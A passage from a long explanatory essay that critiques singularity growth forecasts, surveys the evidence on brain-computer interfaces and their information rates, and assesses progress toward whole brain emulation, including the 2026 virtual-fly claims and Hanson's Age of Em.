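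The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked Kurzweil's choice of milestones as arbitrary. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists compiled by others, which showed the same pattern. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to fit his line, but all the lists may share a bias toward the recent past, because people know far more about it and care more about it. A list may give printing and the telephone an entry each and cover a hundred million years of evolution with one.

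Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, noticed that the chart measures everything backwards from the present. On a chart drawn in an earlier century, using the milestones people then thought important, the line would have run down to that century instead. Suppose milestones happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years before the chart was made. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, and extending the pattern puts infinitely many milestones in the year before the chart was made, whenever that was.

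The logarithmic axes make the line look more impressive than it is. The gap between one past milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the first to the present, so no point for such a gap can lie above the diagonal. If every gap is at least a tenth of that time, the points stay within a band one power of ten wide. On a chart that covers eight powers of ten, from four billion years ago to forty years ago, that band looks like a line, even though the gaps can vary tenfold as a share of the time to the present.

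Yakovenko finds a related weakness in logarithmic charts of population. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Given the scatter in the data, all three were close enough to 1 to be compatible with a simple hyperbola, so a straight line on such a chart does little to narrow down the date. Their own estimate, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, was 2052, give or take ten years.

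Modis went further and argued that growth in nature follows S-curves, whose early part only looks exponential. He fitted an S-curve to his own list of milestones and concluded that the pace of change was already near its peak. Kurzweil would answer that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, and computing gives him some support. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and computing kept getting cheaper. Still, the fact that new technologies took over in the past doesn't guarantee that the next one will arrive in time. Anyone who extends the trend also assumes that research effort will keep growing, as it did in Thorstad's semiconductor example.

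### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis is hard to settle from a growth record alone. Suppose a technology starts at 1 and doubles every two years, with no limit. Two others start at the same level with almost the same growth rate, but follow S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and a million. Both S-curves follow the logistic formula, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached.

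| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

If measurements are accurate to about 10 per cent, the lower ceiling can't be detected until nearly year 14 and the higher one until after year 33. In both cases the technology has by then reached about a tenth of its ceiling, and the unlimited curve would pass that ceiling within another seven years. So thirty years of such data can't distinguish unlimited growth from growth that will stop at a million. Someone who knows the ceiling from a source other than the curve, such as physics or engineering, can do much better.

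Telling steady growth from accelerating growth is also difficult. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a version of the self-improvement loop in which discoveries arrive at random times. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues used, and improvements of 10 per cent each, their approximate formula implies that an observer would need about 29 improvements to detect the acceleration with a 5 per cent risk of error. By then the software would be about 16 times as good as at the start. Nobody measuring real AI research has either of this observer's advantages, which are seeing every improvement as it happens and knowing the two possible growth patterns in advance.

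### What a fitted trend needs

A good fit to the past is only weak support for a prediction, since many different curves may fit equally well. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, who had also written a paper on long-run growth, remarked that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, fits if the modeller adds an error term and doesn't say how the errors behave. To test a curve usefully, a modeller has to specify which errors are plausible, allow for the number of adjustable parameters, and compare rival curves on data not used to fit them.

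The forecaster also needs a reason to expect the process to continue, and evidence for that reason beyond the curve itself. Kremer's model explained why population had accelerated and which link had since failed, so someone watching births and incomes could have seen the failure well before total population fell behind the curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues had a plausible explanation based on cooperation, but little in it would have warned them of falling birth rates.

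The reason for extrapolating a growth trend must still hold near the predicted date. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the population hyperbola as an approximation that is valid only while feedback from population size is weak. That feedback is strong close to the singular date, so the approximation fails in the period where the forecast depends on it.

Finally, the error range has to include uncertainty about the choice of curve and data. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave a margin of 5.5 years, but they calculated it on the assumption that growth was hyperbolic. In later hyperbolic fits to population or output, the date at which the curve becomes infinite ranges from 2004 to 2052. Waiting may also help less than one would expect. In the model that Li and colleagues studied, the uncertainty about the time remaining stays proportional to that time, even when the observer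 knows every parameter. A forecaster who typically misjudges the time remaining by half would be off by five years with ten years to go, and by six months with one year to go.

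## Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil extends his trends to a point where machines outperform the human brain, and he expects people to keep up by connecting their brains to those machines through brain-computer interfaces. Surgeons have already implanted several kinds of these interfaces, so this part of the scenario has a short clinical record.

### Cyborgs and symbiosis

Clynes and Kline (1960) introduced the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space*, a proposal for adapting astronauts. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that carries a little water with it onto land, and thought it more sensible to change the body to suit space. Their cyborg was an organism with added parts that extend its self-regulation and work without conscious attention.

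Their main example was a small capsule that sits under the skin and slowly releases a drug, which researchers had already tried in rats and rabbits. Adding a sensor would create a control loop that measured blood pressure, compared it with a target suited to space, and adjusted the dose accordingly. They also suggested replacing breathing with a fuel cell that would strip the carbon from carbon dioxide and return the oxygen to the body. All this was meant to free the astronaut from the chores of staying alive, and none of it would have made anyone more intelligent. By this definition, a person with an automatic insulin pump is a better example of a cyborg than a person who moves a cursor by thought.

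The idea of joining minds to computers came from the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and would together think as no human brain had ever thought. He called for advances in shared computers, memory, programming languages, and input and output equipment, and did not have implants in mind.

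Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then understood them in seconds. Ordinary computers have since taken over much of that clerical work without surgery. Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last, conceding that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that people would have about 15 years to use the symbiosis, though he said it might be 10 or 500.

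### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close to a neuron can pick up its individual spikes. An electrode farther away records a field potential, the combined activity of thousands of cells. A chip digitises the signal and usually reduces it to a few numbers per electrode, such as the count of spikes in the last 20 milliseconds.

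A decoder then turns those numbers into a command. In a simple cursor decoder, the horizontal speed is a weighted sum,

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ is the activity at the first electrode and w₁ is its weight. A second sum gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, researchers ask a paralysed person to try to follow a moving target with their hand. The brain areas that control the hand are still active, so software can search for the weights that best match the recorded activity to the target's direction. Newer decoders mostly use neural networks, and speech decoders add a language model that picks the likeliest words.

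The output can drive a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice, and the person watches the result and adjusts. People with an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink begin by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and simply move the cursor, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relays the company's own figures.

A decoder can work with a tiny sample of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons because many of them carry information about the same movement. The quality of the sample depends on where the electrodes are.

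Electrodes inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer, record the sharpest signals, but they have to pierce the tissue and stay in place. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Some threads slipped out of the first participant's brain in the weeks after his surgery in 2024, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026). The participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost control of his computer cursor until the company changed its decoding software.

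A sheet of electrodes on the surface of the cortex leaves the tissue intact but mostly records field potentials, which can be enough to decode speech quickly. In 2023, Sean Metzger and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a woman paralysed by a stroke had produced text through 253 surface electrodes at a median of 78 words a minute. About a quarter of the words were wrong, and the vocabulary was limited to about a thousand words.

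The third route avoids opening the skull. Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube, similar to the stents that hold arteries open, which doctors pass up the jugular vein until it lies beside the motor cortex. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* gives a median placement time of 20 minutes. Over a year, none of the study's six participants had a device-related serious adverse event in the brain or blood vessels. The device's drawbacks are that the vein wall separates the electrodes from the neurons and that only some parts of the brain have a suitable vein nearby. People have used the device to move a pointer, click and send messages, which needs much less information than decoding speech.

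### Writing information in

Putting information into the brain is harder than reading it out. A decoder can estimate where someone wants to move a cursor even if it misses most of the relevant neurons. Stimulation has to make the right neurons fire in a pattern that the rest of the brain can use, but current from one electrode spreads to many cells. Researchers know roughly where to stimulate to produce simple sensations, but nobody knows what pattern would convey a fact or an idea.

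The best results so far restore crude versions of a sense. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in *Science* on a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes and felt its touch through another. With touch feedback on, his median time to grasp and move objects fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

Attempts to restore vision have a worse history. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) called implants that stimulate the eye's output cells a complete failure. They wrote that every recipient was still legally blind and that the main companies had gone out of business. A different design, PRIMA, has since done better. It is a wireless chip that sits under the retina and stimulates cells earlier in the visual pathway. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 26 of 32 people tested a year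 after surgery could read meaningfully more letters on an eye chart. All 32 had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. The chip gives them black-and-white vision that is far below normal.

Skills are probably harder to write into a brain than sensations. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, uses the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing, past experience and way of correcting errors. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but doubts that it could replace it, and leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written directly.

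### Counting the bits

Engineers compare interfaces by the information they carry. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The standard formula, usually credited to the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and used in *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs*, gives the bits in each selection as

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)],

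where N is the number of choices and P is the probability that the device selects the intended one. With 32 choices and 95 per cent accuracy, this is 5 − 0.07 − 0.46, or about 4.5 bits. At one selection a second, the device carries about 4.5 bits a second.

At 80 per cent accuracy, errors reduce the same device's rate to 3.3 bits a second. Adding choices helps only modestly, because each doubling of their number adds at most one bit per selection. To reach 10 bits a second at 95 per cent accuracy, the user would need about 1,800 choices at one selection a second, or the original 32 choices at one selection every 0.45 seconds.

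The formula assumes that all choices are equally likely, which isn't true of letters in English. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Someone who used the 32-choice device to spell at one letter a second would write 12 words a minute and convey about 1 bit a second, not 4.5. The 4.5 is therefore not directly comparable with a figure for human speech or typing. A language model can recover some of the difference by offering whole words, so that each selection produces more text.

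Scores are comparable only when they come from the same test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, a headband worn without surgery. In Neuralink's own test, able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Neuralink says that several of its participants reached that range with its implant and that one, whom it calls Nick, passed 10 in his first week. If these figures are right, the implant is roughly as good as a mouse for pointing at a screen, but they come from a company with a product to sell.

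### How fast people can communicate

Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for people to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister argue that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second, so their fingers aren't what limits them. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, which is 10 bits a second at five characters a word and one bit a character. A narrator speaking at the recommended 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits a second.

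Tasks that separate perception from action can test whether movement limits how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in the position in about 5.5 seconds. The puzzle has about 2⁶⁵ possible positions, so he absorbed about 12 bits a second, close to a typist's output. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed about 18 bits a second. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can carry about 1.6 billion bits a second, but almost none of that affects what the person does.

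Zheng and Meister conclude that if Musk connected his brain to a computer, he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so he might as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around this limit.

The exact figure is open to dispute. The rates Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits a second in simple reaction tests to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech in 17 languages at 39. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports other estimates of around 40 to 50 bits a second for conscious processing and cognition.

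A deeper objection comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, which in their view carries most of a person's information. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". Paradromics, which makes implants, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, using 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each, and ten readings a second. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each group of joints is controlled independently, ten times a second. When people walk, they choose where to go, and the spinal cord, muscles and ground determine most of the movement. The objection matters much more for controlling a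 robotic body than for exchanging ideas with an AI system.

All these figures also come from behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that people never express through speech or movement. Jiang considers this an open empirical question but gives a reason to doubt that such a stream exists. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold over evolution, while the rhythms of their activity hardly changed, possibly because those rhythms have to match the speed of muscles. A stream of intentions running a thousand times faster than the body would be unlike anything the brain evolved to produce.

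Even if the true limit is 50 bits a second, a perfect interface would be about five times as fast as a good typist. That would be very useful, but it would do little to close the gap with machines that exchange billions of bits a second.

Recording more of the brain also gives the decoder a new task, which is to identify the words a person wants spoken. Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain because someone means to say it, is reading it, or has decided against saying it. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, says the company's implant can detect words when its first participant tries to say them, imagines saying them or only hears them. If she must confirm each of the decoder's choices, the rate of communication falls back towards the speed at which she makes decisions.

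### The best results for text and speech

The table converts published speeds into bits on the typist's scale, without deducting anything for errors.

| Method | Words a minute | Errors | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting, electrodes in the cortex (2021) | 18 | About 6% of characters | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech, electrodes in the cortex (2024) | About 32 | 2.5% of words | 2.7 |
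| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink (2026) | Up to 40 | None given | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, electrodes in the cortex (2023) | 62 | 24% of words | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, electrodes on the surface (2023) | 78 | 25% of words | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | Not counted | 10 |
| Recommended narration | 160 | Not counted | 13 |

Apart from the Neuralink figure, each implant result comes from a single participant. Francis Willett and colleagues published the handwriting result and the 62-word speech result in *Nature*. The handwriting came from a man with a spinal injury, and the speech came from a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

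The slower speech system may be the most useful to patients because it is more accurate. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that it let a man with ALS hold conversations using a 125,000-word vocabulary, with 97.5 per cent of words correct. The faster system produced 78 words a minute but got one word in four wrong, which makes conversation exhausting. None of these systems had reached the speed of an advanced typist, let alone an ordinary speaker.

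### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin a "pivotal" trial, a larger study that the agency requires before it will consider a device for sale. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial is open to people with ALS and will test the implant's long-term safety and whether participants can control digital devices by thought. The company says more than 30 people have taken part in its studies, up from 21 in January. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that permission for a trial isn't approval of the implant, and that success wouldn't automatically let Neuralink sell it. Neuralink's announcement didn't include the number of participants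 or the length of the trial.

Synchron began testing a second, fully wireless version of the Stentrode in the spring, after ten people in the United States and Australia had received the first. By November it had paused the trial because the lead that carries signals from the implant to its electronics did not perform as expected. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), relaying a report in *Wired*, adds that the company found no safety problem, paused the trial without an FDA order and now builds the lead itself. Synchron is also designing a device that will go "beyond blood vessels", in the words of its website, to reach several brain regions at once, which suggests that it sees limits in its original route.

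Paradromics is at an earlier stage. Its first trial participant, a 68-year-old woman with a disease similar to ALS, received an implant with more than 400 electrodes in June. By September she was talking to her grandchildren on the phone through a computer voice, according to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn't Speak*. The company hadn't published a speed or an error rate. She can still move some of her speech muscles, so her case may be easier than that of someone who is completely paralysed. The company plans to enrol ten people.

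Science Corporation owns the PRIMA retinal chip, which has the strongest trial evidence of any device discussed here but connects a camera to the eye rather than a computer to the cortex. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million in funding. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but had no results in people at launch.

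### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

Every participant in these trials had lost an ability such as movement, speech or sight, and the implants restored part of it. The singularity scenario requires people to exceed the normal human range in intellectual work, which no implant has been shown to make possible.

Nick's cursor score appears to come closest to enhancement, since he beat the average able-bodied mouse user in Neuralink's test. But it is still within the range of healthy people, and pointing at a screen isn't an intellectual ability. Work on memory is more relevant. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in epilepsy patients from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They then stimulated it with patterns modelled on each patient's own successful attempts to remember. Performance on memory tests rose by about a third compared with the same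 patients' performance without that stimulation. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would lift a healthy person above the normal range.

For a healthy volunteer, the risks of an implant would also outweigh the benefits at present. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and typing with the implant would be slower than typing by hand. The volunteer could use the implant to consult an AI system, but a phone already makes that possible without surgery.

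### Kurzweil's nanorobots

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil proposes connecting brains to computers without surgery. He expects that during the 2030s, microscopic robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the cortex to artificial neurons in the cloud. He thinks this will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

The existing device most similar to these nanorobots is the Stentrode, which also travels through the blood vessels. It is several millimetres wide, about a thousand times the width of a capillary, and rests in one large vein. Nanorobots would have to reach the smallest vessels without blocking them, hold their position, draw power, send data out through the skull, and both read and write neural signals. Nobody has demonstrated a device that does all of this in an animal, let alone a person.

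Neuralink's implant also has only 1,024 electrodes for the human cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons, or one for every 16 million. One electrode for every thousand neurons would take 16 million electrodes, or 14 more doublings. If the number doubled every year, implants would reach that level around 2040. But Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, 14 doublings would take about a century. A new technology could break the trend, as Kurzweil would expect, but it would have to do so almost immediately to meet his date.

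Kurzweil's answer to the ten-bit limit is to enlarge the cortex itself, whereas Musk wants a faster channel between a person and a separate machine. Zheng and Meister measured people with ordinary brains, and they find it puzzling that the brain pursues only one train of thought at a time. If artificial cortex could follow many at once and pass only the conclusions to its owner, a slow conscious channel might matter less. No experiment has tested this, because nobody has joined working artificial cortex to a human brain. It is also unclear how much of the resulting intelligence would belong to the person, since most of the thinking would happen in the cloud and reach them as a short message.

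Medical trials add further delay. Nearly three years passed between Neuralink's first implant and permission for its pivotal trial, and Michigan Medicine will follow the first Paradromics participant for six years, until 2032. If the first volunteer received nanorobots in 2034, six years of observation would end in 2040.

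## Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation would replace a person's brain with software, whereas Kurzweil's nanorobots would add artificial cortex to a living brain. Emulation is the most extreme form of human enhancement in the singularity scenario, because the person would become a program that anyone with enough hardware could speed up or duplicate.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the roadmap that later researchers still start from. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Let x(t) be a system's state at time t, I(t) its inputs and O(t) its outputs. Then

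x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A simulation only has to turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs. An emulation must also have the same rule, f, for moving from one state to the next, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

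No emulation could match a brain exactly for long, because tiny differences can grow in a chaotic system. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the emulation keep behaving in ways the original brain might have.

### From tissue to software

Technicians first preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the experts at the roadmap's 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.

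Researchers must then infer whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strongly, and how the connection changes with use. They put these values into a model that updates every neuron from moment to moment, and attach the model to a simulated or robotic body. Finally, they check the model against the original. For an insect or a snail, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training the animal before the scan and testing whether the emulation has the trained response.

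Emulating a brain requires knowing how its parts affect one another, but not how they produce thought. It also requires what physicists call scale separation, which means that behavior at one level can be modeled without tracking the smaller details beneath it. A program that emulates an old computer can ignore the electrons in its chips, because only the bits affect the calculation. But the smallest eddies in a turbulent fluid affect the largest, so a model can't leave them out. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, a model of neurons and synapses can't emulate them, however good the scan. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected a workable level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that include the chemistry inside each cell, but the question is still open.

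### Maps from worm to human

| Nervous system | Neurons | Largest map showing individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten nervous systems |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 in the brain | Whole brains of both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, took 15 years and combined sections from several animals. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024. On 3 September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), the project took ten years, including 44 person-years of proofreading. The map includes the nerve fibres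 in the neck and the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that control movement.

Mammal brains are much harder to map. The mouse sample, from the MICrONS project (2025), contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain has, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's. Software detected those synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people had fully proofread 104 of roughly 16,000 cells by the 2025 report.

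### Why wiring alone may not be enough

The worm's connectome has been available for forty years, but nobody has turned it into a program with the worm's full range of behaviour. One reason is that electron microscopes show where neurons touch but reveal little about the chemistry there, such as which receptors a synapse has. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that couldn't be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides.

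Recordings of a living brain could supply some of the missing values, but the most complete so far, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. In mammals, physical limits may rule out recordings this complete for the foreseeable future. The researchers therefore recommend measuring everything in small animals to learn how structure determines function, then applying that rule to larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that such a rule exists or that it would carry over from a fly to a person.

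The wiring does contain a lot of information. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain from its connectome, using very simple neurons and estimates of which synapses excite and which inhibit. It correctly predicted how several circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But these behaviours are close to reflexes, so they are probably the easiest to recover from wiring. The model also leaves out hunger, which changes how a fly reacts to sugar.

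### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

Its technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The company connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses a handful of them, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, generate the walking movements. The visual activity shown has little effect on what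 the virtual fly does, and learning is largely missing.

The Carboncopies Foundation promotes brain emulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down a success. Yet its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the connectome serves only as a switch for routines built into the body, which could turn even random signals into plausible steps.

Bing Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked, although its "brain" came from an animal without legs. This shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain model. The experiment didn't reproduce Eon's method, which Eon hadn't fully disclosed. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about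 connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's own account describes hand-chosen settings and controllers trained by imitation. Peer reviewers of *The digital sphinx* accepted its warning but objected that Brunton's team hadn't tried a random network in place of the worm's. Worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have contributed a useful rhythm.

Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

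The male connectome set off another wave of claims in September. A graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had a fly moving in *Minecraft* within two days, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes other flies that played *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title, which appeared to play a music game, had been trained so heavily on one track that it couldn't play others. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Connecting a published map to a game had become easy, but finding out how the mapped neurons behave is much harder.

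More convincing evidence would come from inside the model. When a fly turns, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons and keeps track of the fly's heading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking for this bump in the model. Sandberg and Bostrom's test of a trained response would be stricter, because it concerns one animal's memory rather than something all flies share.

### What a human brain would cost

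A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Proofreading the male fly took about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would take more than 22 million person-years, even without allowing for the greater size and complexity of human neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. That estimate may already be too high, because newer AI tracing makes far fewer errors. The 2025 report says that proofreading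 now costs about as much as imaging, at least for samples of around a cubic millimetre.

Imaging would still be very expensive. A mouse brain would produce about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of images, and a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. If cost rises in proportion, imaging a human brain would cost between $400 billion and $840 billion. The Wellcome plan for a mouse brain needed 20 electron microscopes for five years, so a human brain would need at least 40,000 for as long. These estimates are based on present microscopes, and a faster type could change them a great deal.

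Running the emulation might be the easier part. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take 26 to 340 million billion operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so between 4,500 and 9,000 of them would provide the memory. The largest AI data centres already have far more chips than that. But the estimate leaves out the traffic between chips, which may be the tighter limit. The computing requirements would also rise steeply if an emulation had to include the chemistry inside each cell.

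The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". The institute has an author on the 2025 report, so this estimate isn't independent of that report. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, which makes its arrival hard to date. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

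### The Age of Em

A company with emulated researchers could make as many copies of its best one as its hardware allowed and run each copy faster than a human brain. The copies would count as extra researchers in Jones's equation, so emulation could set off very rapid growth without anyone designing a mind from scratch.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. A typical em in his account thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so it experiences a year in under nine hours. A thousand such ems would do a million years of thinking in one calendar year, but a physical experiment would seem to them to take 1,000 times as long.

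Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Because an employer can always make another copy, competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. The economy doubles about every month, fast enough to count as the next jump in his sequence of growth modes. The era might last only a year or two, though a typical em would experience more than a thousand years. Ordinary humans can't compete for work, so they live on their investments if they have any.

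Hanson's scenario is also conditional. He assumes that emulation arrives before any other kind of human-level AI and that nobody understands the copied minds well enough to redesign them much, then applies ordinary economics. If cheaper machine minds came first, companies would have little reason to employ ems. That order looks much more likely now than it did in 2016, since AI already does a substantial share of the work at leading AI companies, while nobody has fully emulated a worm. AI could also speed up neuroscience, as it already has for tracing neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that emulated people could supply large amounts of trusted human judgement while superintelligence is being developed, but they would have to arrive in time.

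### Would the copy be the same person?

Emulated scientists would do the same research whether or not they were the people whose brains had been scanned. But a person who hoped to keep up with machines by becoming software might not survive if the emulation were someone else. Sandberg and Bostrom put personal identity at the top of their scale of success, then set it aside as a philosophical problem.

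In his 2010 paper, Chalmers first considers whether a brain copied into a computer would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If the final system weren't conscious, consciousness must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded while the patient sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably remain. Searle had considered a similar operation and thought that fading was possible: patients going blind might hear their own voice calmly describing what was in front of them.

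Even a conscious copy might be a different person from the original. Chalmers sets out an argument for each side. The argument that the copy is someone else starts with a scan that leaves the original person, Dave, alive and well. The copy then seems clearly to be a second person. Destroying Dave's brain during the scan wouldn't change the copy, so the copy still wouldn't be Dave, and Dave would have died.

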